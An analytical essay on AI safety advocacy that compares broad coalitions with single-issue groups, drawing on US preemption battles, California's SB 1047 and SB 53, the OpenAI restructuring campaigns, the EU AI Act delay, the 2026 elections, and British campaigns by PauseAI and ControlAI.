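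Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before a court could rule on the challenges to it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law had lost "many important safety and testing requirements". A coalition can therefore win every vote on preemption in Washington and still lose the state laws it was defending. In Connecticut that month, the governor signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

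The president's order told officials drafting a federal law to leave state child-safety laws alone. This met the main objection of many parents' groups, but not the objections of unions and AI safety groups. If the parents' groups had settled for that exception, the coalition would have lost some of its most persuasive members.

The main proposals in Congress in 2026 came from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their June draft, which one safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups, including SEIU, asked congressional leaders to reject the pair's Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, saying it would "effectively kill state AI safeguards". The signatories, listed by the advertising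 watchdog Check My Ads, range from the Communications Workers of America to Folk Alliance International.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main requirements that AI safety groups had been seeking from states. Savings clauses protect state rules on minors and on businesses that use AI, so AI safety groups would give up more under the bill than most of their allies.

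On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stronger state laws survive. Twenty organisations had asked the Senate for this in a September letter, but the letter is only one possible cause of the change. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress two weeks before the summary appeared, so Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. The summer's incidents had also made weak rules harder to defend.

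As of the start of December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Trahan has not published the full text of the revised bill, and someone will have to decide which state laws count as more protective. CCIA still argues for a single national set of rules. Its economist estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.

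### Two California bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, and pointed to hackers attacking infrastructure and to biological weapons.

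A business coalition told California legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047 (California Chamber of Commerce, *Vote “No” on SB 1047*, 2024). OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate instead. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

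After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more openness from AI developers. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used the report to shape a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The state Senate's official staff analysis, *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), describes both bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
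|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and guard against catastrophic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Shutdown mechanism, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the state's emergency office |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
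| Governor | Veto | Signature |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and starts planning for a public computing cluster for researchers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that these duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Wiener's office similarly described the bill as writing voluntary commitments into law.

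It would be too simple to say that the bill only shrank. The first version of SB 53 covered little more than whistleblowers and the computing cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* records no timely opposition to it. In July 2025 Wiener added the rules on transparency, and Encode AI (2025) welcomed them. Then the bill contracted again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", of which these matter most:

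- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The annual revenue that makes a company a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models that they use internally, and instead send the state a confidential summary.
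- Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models.

The last change is awkward for groups that were also fighting preemption in Washington, because they accepted a small version of it in Sacramento.

It is harder to tell whether the coalition grew. The analysis of SB 53 lists 48 supporters. About 20 work mainly on AI, and the rest include three labour organisations (among them the state's federation of unions), children's advocates, the University of California, the California Democratic Party and several small technology firms. They score about 0.77 on the California study's measure of diversity. But SB 1047 had also attracted allies from outside AI by the end. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, SEIU California and the National Organization for Women all asked Newsom to sign it. The state federation's support gave SB 53 more influence in Sacramento, where unions matter a great deal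 to Democrats, but other unions had already backed SB 1047.

The opposition changed more. SB 53 had eight listed opponents, all trade or business associations. No AI developer was listed by name, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Three of the associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, had said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill.

The votes also suggest that a larger coalition did not make the difference. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7. It had passed SB 1047 by 41 to 9, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour of SB 1047, because California lets absent members add their votes later. The legislature passed both bills, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

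Newsom's published reasons do not fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. His veto message said that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence, and his own experts' report had supplied one by the time he signed SB 53. But he had also objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, and SB 53 has the same limitation. A more likely reason is that the final version of SB 53 cost companies little and followed recommendations he had commissioned. Encode told CalMatters that his office had helped shape the final amendments.

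The coalition grew somewhat, but the large cuts to the bill probably mattered more to the outcome. The sponsors still deserve credit for returning within months of a veto with a text the governor could accept, since California might otherwise have had his report but no law.

### The campaigns over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later put its commercial work into a company that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have left the charity with shares in the company but no control over it. Two campaigns asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to intervene. Both officials are legally required to ensure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose, so neither campaign needed a new law.

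EyesOnOpenAI was a coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. More than 50 organisations signed its petition in April 2025. They argued mainly that if OpenAI had built its fortune as a charity, the public should receive its full value through a body independent of the company.

Not For Private Gain published an open letter the same month. Its signatories were mostly individuals, including about ten former OpenAI employees, law professors and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted the charity to stay in control so that someone with no duty to investors could put safety first. Margaret Mitchell also signed, although in 2023 she had criticised the call for a six-month pause. The two camps found it easier to agree about who should control a company than about extinction.

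On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Its chairman said that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed a modified restructuring to go ahead on several conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
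- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The company must tell the attorneys general about major changes to the way it is governed.

The campaigners had wanted more. The Foundation kept about 26% of the company, and investors were freed from the old caps on their profits, which would have sent any surplus to the charity. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would have to restrain a company that most of them also run. The strength of the conditions depends on how willing the attorneys general are to enforce them.

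OpenAI was also under pressure from others. Musk was suing to stop the restructuring, and Meta had asked California's attorney general to block it. Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan before either April letter appeared. In September 2025 both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of people who had been using ChatGPT, and those deaths gave them their own reason to insist on safety conditions. OpenAI's reference to civic leaders is some evidence that the campaigns mattered, but a company has an obvious interest in saying that it listened to the community rather than to a rival's lawyers.

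The campaigns' most useful contribution may have been legal work. Not For Private Gain explained in detail how the original plan conflicted with OpenAI's founding documents, and public officials can use such an argument without paying for it. This fits Dwidar's account of coalitions as suppliers of information better than the theory that officials mainly look at who signed.

### A European defeat

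The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff or police use to assess suspects. Most of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also loosen rules on personal data.

A few days before the European Commission published its proposal, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions warned that it would be "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group known for suing technology companies, were prominent in the campaign. They wanted the Commission to keep the existing protections unchanged.

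They lost on the main point. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay by comfortable majorities, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. The duties for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

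The campaigners got what they wanted on some details. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer register systems in a public database if they judged those systems exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final text kept the registration requirement. It also set fixed start dates, whereas the Commission had proposed a start that depended partly on when technical standards were ready. The law gained a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, though the scandal over xAI's Grok probably contributed more to that than the organisations that had signed the letter.

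It is hard to see how a better coalition could have changed the main decision. The bodies that write technical standards were late, so companies faced duties without agreed instructions for meeting them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause. European leaders were also preoccupied with falling behind the United States and China. Many of the politicians who voted for delay had voted for the AI Act itself, and could say they were fixing its timetable without changing its aims.

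The coalition's make-up may have contributed. Digital rights groups dominated it, and members of the European Parliament who worried about industry would have expected those groups to object. The coalition had few business allies to argue that delay would be costly, although companies that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 had some reason to do so. Groups concerned with advanced-AI risk had less at stake, because the amendment did not postpone the AI Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

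### The 2026 elections

Some American campaigners have tried to make candidates lose votes for opposing AI regulation. On 7 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterm elections, Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Candidates had little time to change their positions before polling day, so the letter may have served mainly to prepare for later elections.

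The same day, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with a similar name and aim, said it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's main network. The candidates came from both parties (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The super PAC is itself a coalition of donors, with money from AI company employees and two unions of teachers and academics.

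It eventually opposed five candidates in the general election, and all five lost. Tomorrow Together, a group led by Democratic campaigners, opposed six, who also lost. In a post-election guide in *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts eleven losses out of eleven, but warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing to the Democrats. Jon Husted, the Republican senator for Ohio, is on both groups' lists, so the eleven targets were ten people.

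Most of the ten were Republicans in competitive seats in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. If each had an 80% chance of losing without these groups' involvement, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time (0.8^10). In a real election, results tend to move together, so all ten losing is more likely than that. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, is more interesting because a swing to the Democrats cannot explain it. But he lost to a democratic socialist, and voters may have wanted someone further to the left for many reasons.

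Party explains the results better than AI policy does. Gage's account of the main races outside safe seats covers both Leading the Future and Public First, the network that favours tighter rules:

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won; Jimmy Gomez lost | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

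The two networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district. The industry's candidate, the Democrat Moskowitz, beat Singer, the Republican whom Public First supported. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, where any Democrat would probably have beaten a Republican.

Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent about $15 million for him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The industry therefore removed an opponent but gained nothing on policy. The result also showed that money does not reliably win elections for either side.

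Other evidence is suggestive but has similar problems. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election were "boosters". This would be stronger evidence if boosters were rare among the Republicans who kept their seats. The ratings also show that the parties were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres. Voters who rejected a Republican over data centres did not necessarily want audits of frontier models.

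An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects and did not establish which way the issue moved voters. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the main campaign issue. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey as evidence that data centres mattered there. They may have, but a wave of that size also produces surprises in districts without data centres.

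The election did weaken one of the industry's threats, which is that a super PAC might advertise against a legislator. Fear of this influences even legislators the super PAC never targets. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how cryptocurrency donors built that fear by backing safe candidates and then advertising their success rate. Their main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future was also weak in competitive races. It lost three prominent ones, and it spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

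Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and state races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Campaigns test their advertisements, so this is reasonable evidence that the message was useful to them, though it doesn't show whether the message affected the results. Pressure inside the industry also had an effect before anyone voted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after protests by technology workers, whom Guardrails Alliance had helped to rally.

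### Blocking a law and passing one

A bill has to survive every stage to become law, so its opponents need to stop it only once. California's SB 1047, for example, won every floor vote before the governor vetoed it. With an 80% chance of surviving each of five decisions, a bill has about a 33% chance of becoming law (0.8^5).

By the same arithmetic, a blocking coalition is less likely to win every time as the other side keeps trying. If opponents of preemption have an 80% chance of defeating each attempt, they have a 33% chance of defeating five in a row. By December 2026 they had faced more than five, counting the bills, the executive order and the agency's statement. The industry can lose several times and try again, but a coalition that disbands after a victory may not be there for the next attempt.

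Partners also need to agree on less to block a measure than to pass one. The 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 did not have to agree on what state AI laws should require. In September 2026 another group asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace the development of AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) names 24 states in all, nearly all of them with Democratic attorneys general. Although the second letter came after alarming incidents, fewer states and far fewer Republicans joined it than the first.

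As the European campaign shows, blocking a change is easier only when delay helps the blockers. American legislators could drop preemption from a budget or defence bill and carry on as before. In Brussels, doing nothing meant that the high-risk duties would begin in August 2026 without the standards that companies were waiting for. Most governments thought that was worse than amending the law, so the deadline helped those seeking amendments, even though the campaigners were defending the law as it stood.

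The OpenAI campaign avoided both kinds of vote. The campaigners had to persuade only two officials, who already had the power to refuse, and they obtained safety conditions more specific than anything in SB 53. But the campaign relied on charity law, which applied to OpenAI because it began as a charity. A campaign to put the same conditions on Google, Meta or xAI, which were never charities, would have to go through a legislature.

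## Broad coalitions compared with narrowly focused groups

A small group such as PauseAI can spend its time on joint campaigns with unions, parents' groups and churches, or on campaigning alone for what it most wants. People who agree about the danger of advanced AI disagree about this choice, largely because they expect different things from politicians.

### The case for breadth

The simplest argument for a broad coalition is that it has more people. In spring 2026, before that year's alarming news brought in many more supporters, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave it more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who reliably came to events. It hopes one day to have 20 volunteers in each of the UK's 650 parliamentary constituencies, which would take 13,000 people. The big unions and churches already have members almost everywhere.

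PauseAI UK's organiser reported that most of the AI safety people consulted liked the idea of using other worries about AI as "a force multiplier on shared policy goals". Da Rui and Fournes, who want a movement large enough to matter within two or three years, write that this "requires a broad church". Another advocate of coalitions wants campaigners to go to unions, churches and town halls, "talking to them as equals", and thinks the best common ground is concern about the concentration of wealth and power.

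Trusted organisations can also reach people who would ignore a stranger's leaflet. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main differences were that those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising than those who withdrew. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that PauseAI should train local organisers who recruit people they know. The study supports working through unions and churches at least as strongly, because their members already know each other.

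A coalition with a mixed membership can get a hearing from more than one political party, but only if its organisers recruit with that aim. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which an experienced activist founded in 2026, wants a treaty between the United States and China. Its members include an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, two unions with about 1,000 members each, and the Pitt Democrats. The unions bring in far more people than a student group could. But the coalition includes a Democratic club and no Republican one, so it will find it harder to get a hearing from Republicans.

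### The case for focus

Da Rui and Fournes want many kinds of supporters, but they write that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". If half the letters an MP receives about AI ask for a pause and half ask for lower electricity bills, the MP can do something about bills and tell everyone that the government has listened, without doing anything about a pause.

PauseAI UK has further reasons for sticking to one issue. Its name contains its demand, so a future leader would find it awkward to weaken that demand. It also expects people frightened by news about AI to look for a group that works specifically on AI, as tens of thousands seem to have done in September 2026. Many of its members had never campaigned before, and it avoids party politics partly to keep them comfortable.

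A determined minority can beat a large public that cares only a little. PauseAI UK's plans quote an American who dealt with the sugar lobby and received five weeks of calls from people whose jobs depended on sugar. The callers included mayors and the makers of pumps and boxes, so the example is better evidence for focusing on a single demand than for recruiting a single type of member.

Focused groups can also act quickly. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A coalition that needed a union's executive committee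 to approve each sentence would have struggled to move that fast.

Campaigners who favour a narrow focus fear that a group will drift towards side issues until it no longer works on its original aim. Staying out of coalitions does not remove this danger, because a focused group has to manage its own recruits almost as carefully as it would manage partners. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The Australian group therefore keeps steering conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

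### An argument about the London march

Shortly before PauseAI UK marched with Pull the Plug in February 2026, its organiser asked other people in AI safety, in an online discussion, what they thought of the plan. The organiser had noticed that most of them supported joint protests in theory but had misgivings about actual partners. The argument for the march was that Pull the Plug's organisers were sincere and good to work with, and that separate demands would keep PauseAI UK's message clear.

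Some readers were unconvinced. One said many people fear alliances whose members mean different things by the same words. Another thought Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies would "probably be a disaster", arguing that much of the public has been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. A third replied that assembly members have time to hear experts before they decide.

The most substantial reply came from a critic who thought the movement's main problem was getting people to understand several things at once: AI is steadily becoming more capable; the companies are aiming for systems far beyond any human and plan to use AI to build better AI; nobody knows how to reliably control the motives of such systems; and competition makes it hard for any one company or country to stop. Listeners tend to picture a better chatbot instead. The critic thought talk of present harms unconnected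 to these points was "more of a distraction than a help".

The critic would have felt differently if good policies already existed and lacked only votes. But the critic thought the policies that would help were "rather radical", such as a ban on private individuals owning more than eight of the specialised chips that run AI, or a pause negotiated with China. Politicians would adopt such measures only if they had a nearly accurate picture of the danger.

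The organiser and the critic disagree less than they seem to, because they have different policies in mind. A legislator can vote for compulsory audits without believing that superintelligence is possible. But a treaty with China would be expensive and companies would fight it for years, so a government that did not understand the reason for it would probably give in. The critic is right that explanation has to come first for that kind of policy.

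However, not everyone in a legislature needs the same understanding. A prime minister and a few advisers might have to follow the whole argument, while most backbenchers mainly need to know that their voters want the treaty. Coalition partners can supply those voters and can also get a campaigner into the meetings where the argument is explained.

Understanding may not be enough either. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which is close to one of the critic's points. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. It does not list a ban or a pause. Either Burnham did not think the danger justified more, or he thought he could not get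 more. A large body of organised voters might persuade him that he could get more, but it would do less to persuade him that the danger justified more.

### Rules that miss the danger

Another critic of PauseAI objected that a coalition of artists, environmentalists and AI ethicists would probably settle on rules that have little to do with extinction, such as rules on image generators. The critic added that the coalition might even make matters worse by burdening independent researchers and strengthening the biggest companies. This could easily happen, because most allies joined the AI debate over some other harm and will put their effort into rules that address it.

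A coalition's membership does not determine what it demands. Supporters of California's SB 53 included unions and children's advocates, yet the law regulates only the developers of the most capable models. Before signing on to a proposal, an AI group can check whether the rule would cover a company that had trained a dangerous model but not released it, and whether it would let anyone outside the company inspect or stop the model. A rule on labelling images fails both tests, while an audit requirement passes if it covers models that companies use internally and lets the regulator act on the results.

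The group also has to compare a small chance of a large gain with a larger chance of a small one. Suppose it has a 2% chance of winning a pause by working alone, and the same effort in a coalition would give it a 20% chance of winning compulsory audits. The coalition is the better choice if audits would reduce the danger by more than a tenth as much as a pause would. Labels on AI-generated images would reduce it by almost nothing, so even a 90% chance of getting them would not justify the effort. Nobody knows the real figures, but guessing them forces a group to say how much it values a compromise.

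This sum leaves out how audits would affect the chance of a pause. They could make one more likely by uncovering alarming facts, or less likely by persuading politicians that the problem is solved. A reader of the appeal by da Rui and Fournes passed on a related fear, that the industry would take over any regulator the movement created and use it to protect itself, and gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to regulate railways. Another reader replied that the same objection would apply to every attempt to regulate AI, including quiet diplomacy. That reply is fair, but a coalition can still lower the risk by asking for rules that apply only to the largest developers and do not depend on one regulator's goodwill.

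### What focused groups have achieved in Britain

Britain has the best record of what single-issue AI groups can achieve on their own. In August 2025 PauseAI UK, which runs on about £100,000 a year, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which 63 politicians accused the company of failing to keep its AI safety commitments. The *TIME* article that broke the story established that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had not had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next main model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was at least part of the reason. This is plausible, though the article may have put more pressure on the company than the letter did.

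The group then helped organise a debate on AI safety for MPs. It sent every MP a memo and drafted parts of some speeches. The MP who opened the debate on 10 December 2025 thanked two PauseAI organisers by name for their help, according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Other events reached fewer people. Only two MPs and one peer came to PauseAI UK's screening of a documentary about SB 1047.

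ControlAI has more staff and has concentrated on briefing politicians one at a time. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed in several countries by March 2026. The most detailed assessment of the British work is a forum post, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), whose two authors acknowledge that their group collaborates with ControlAI. It reports that about three full-time advisers, who started with no contacts in December 2024, had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026 and gathered 125 signatures from lawmakers, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

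ControlAI gained supporters quickly, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. Zero Hour, a group campaigning for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. Zero Hour had an easier subject, since Parliament had already accepted that climate change was an emergency, but it asked parliamentarians to support a particular bill, and ControlAI asked for less. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Its sentence about extinction only reports what scientists and company heads have said. A Labour MP could therefore sign without believing that AI might kill everyone and without supporting a ban.

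The September letter is better evidence of commitment because it asked for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and members of at least four parties. So a focused group can win support from several parties without a mixed coalition. In Britain an adviser can simply ask to see politicians from each party, and superintelligence had not yet become a party issue.

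Clear briefings also led to clear speeches. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international prohibition. But supporters of a single demand can still want other things. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Luciana Berger, the peer leading ControlAI's parliamentary campaign. She would count it as success if the government recognised the threat and put guardrails in place, and also if it made a "serious and significant investment" in British AI. A PauseAI member might object to that investment.

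Signatures have led to debates and proposals but not yet to a law.

| Action | Support | What had followed by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | 63 politicians | Early government access to the company's next main model |
| ControlAI's statement on binding regulation | 125 lawmakers by May 2026 | Two debates in the House of Lords, no regulation |
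| Amendment on powers to shut down AI, March 2026 | 11 co-sponsors | No vote |
| Bill and letter for a ban, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | Government opposition |

The amendment came closest to changing the law. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input as an addition to the government's cyber security bill. It would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened catastrophe, and required a report every six months on possible causes, including superintelligence. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text. On 16 June the Commons voted down three other changes to the bill and passed it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the votes.

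Sobel's bill for a ban had even less chance. A backbench MP can introduce a bill with a short speech, but such bills seldom become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers rejected the ban but were exploring narrower measures on national security. The day before Sobel spoke, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament what the government was doing about that summer's AI incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He presented the action as a response to the incidents themselves.

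Burnham likewise credited others when he announced his guardrails. In the exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he mentions the AI Security Institute, the heads of AI companies and other national leaders. But he also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and the September letter had asked him to use that position to seek an international agreement. Politicians do not always acknowledge campaigners, and a prime minister takes less risk in warning about self-improving AI if dozens of parliamentarians have already done so.

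Some of the groups' ideas may reappear in other people's proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a "power to stop" much like the one in Sobel's amendment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said that Burnham's principles echoed its report. The committee could have concluded that such a power was needed without a campaign, but Parliament already had the amendment's text because a campaign had supplied it.

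The focused approach's weakness is clearest in its access to ministers. According to lgonza, government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI had chosen to lobby backbenchers. But ministers decide which bills get time, and several large unions help to fund the Labour Party, so an alliance with one of those unions might help a bill more than another thirty signatures would.

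### The nuclear freeze and the landmine ban

Two older campaigns had large, mixed memberships and one short demand each, but very different results. In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and each could verify that the other had stopped. Churches, unions, doctors, scientists and hundreds of local councils backed the proposal. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York, and that year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

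Congress was harder to win over. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after opponents had weakened it. An amendment would have ended any freeze that did not lead to arms reductions within a set time, and the resolution only urged the president to negotiate. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn.

Later in May 1983 the House voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The House has 435 members, so at least 80 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. They could tell worried voters that they supported a freeze, though they had not stopped a single weapon. The movement may still have pushed President Reagan towards the arms talks that produced a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, though historians disagree about how much it contributed.

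The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 with six organisations and had grown to more than 1,000, in about 60 countries, by 1997. Its members included veterans, doctors, human rights groups, aid agencies and churches. They wanted governments to stop using, making, storing and selling anti-personnel mines, and to pay for clearing old mines and helping survivors. The campaign refused to accept exceptions. When the United States asked for one to protect South Korea, the other negotiators turned it down, and the Americans did not join the treaty, which 122 countries signed in December 1997.

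The landmine campaign could tell voters whether their government had signed the treaty. Members of Congress, by contrast, could support the nuclear freeze in general but vote against it in practice. The landmine campaigners could also bypass the most reluctant powers, because the Canadian government invited willing countries to negotiate outside the United Nations' usual disarmament talks, where a single country could block agreement. The freeze needed both the United States and the Soviet Union, so either could prevent it.

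A treaty on advanced AI would be closer to the freeze in this respect. The landmine ban saved lives without the United States, Russia or China joining, because every country that stopped laying mines made some place safer. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave most of the leading developers free to continue.

Landmines also had modest military value, no large industry depended on them, and photographs showed what they did to children. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI, companies have invested heavily in it, and nobody has yet been hurt by a superintelligence. A treaty's definition of superintelligence would also need updating as training methods improve. Even the landmine treaty has proved fragile. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear Russia.

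The nuclear freeze campaign is also an imperfect guide. Governments owned the warheads and could decide to stop making them, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to customers who would not want to lose it. People in 1982 also knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and AI has no comparable example. However, PauseAI UK points out that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, which might make an AI treaty easier to enforce than many people assume.

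British climate campaigners had more success with a demand that one parliament could grant. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would require governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. lgonza describes a coalition of more than 100 organisations, about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs who signed a motion of support. Signing a motion commits an MP to very little, but the campaign asked for a specific law and could see whether it passed. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

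### Who joins and what they ask for

People arguing about broad coalitions often confuse which organisations a campaign admits with how many demands it makes. Each can be broad or narrow, which gives four combinations.

| | One demand | Many demands |
|---|---|---|
| **One organisation, or several of one type** | ControlAI's campaign for a ban on superintelligence | Encode's work on both biased algorithms and catastrophic risk |
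| **Organisations of many types** | The International Campaign to Ban Landmines | The Pro-Human AI Declaration, with 33 principles |

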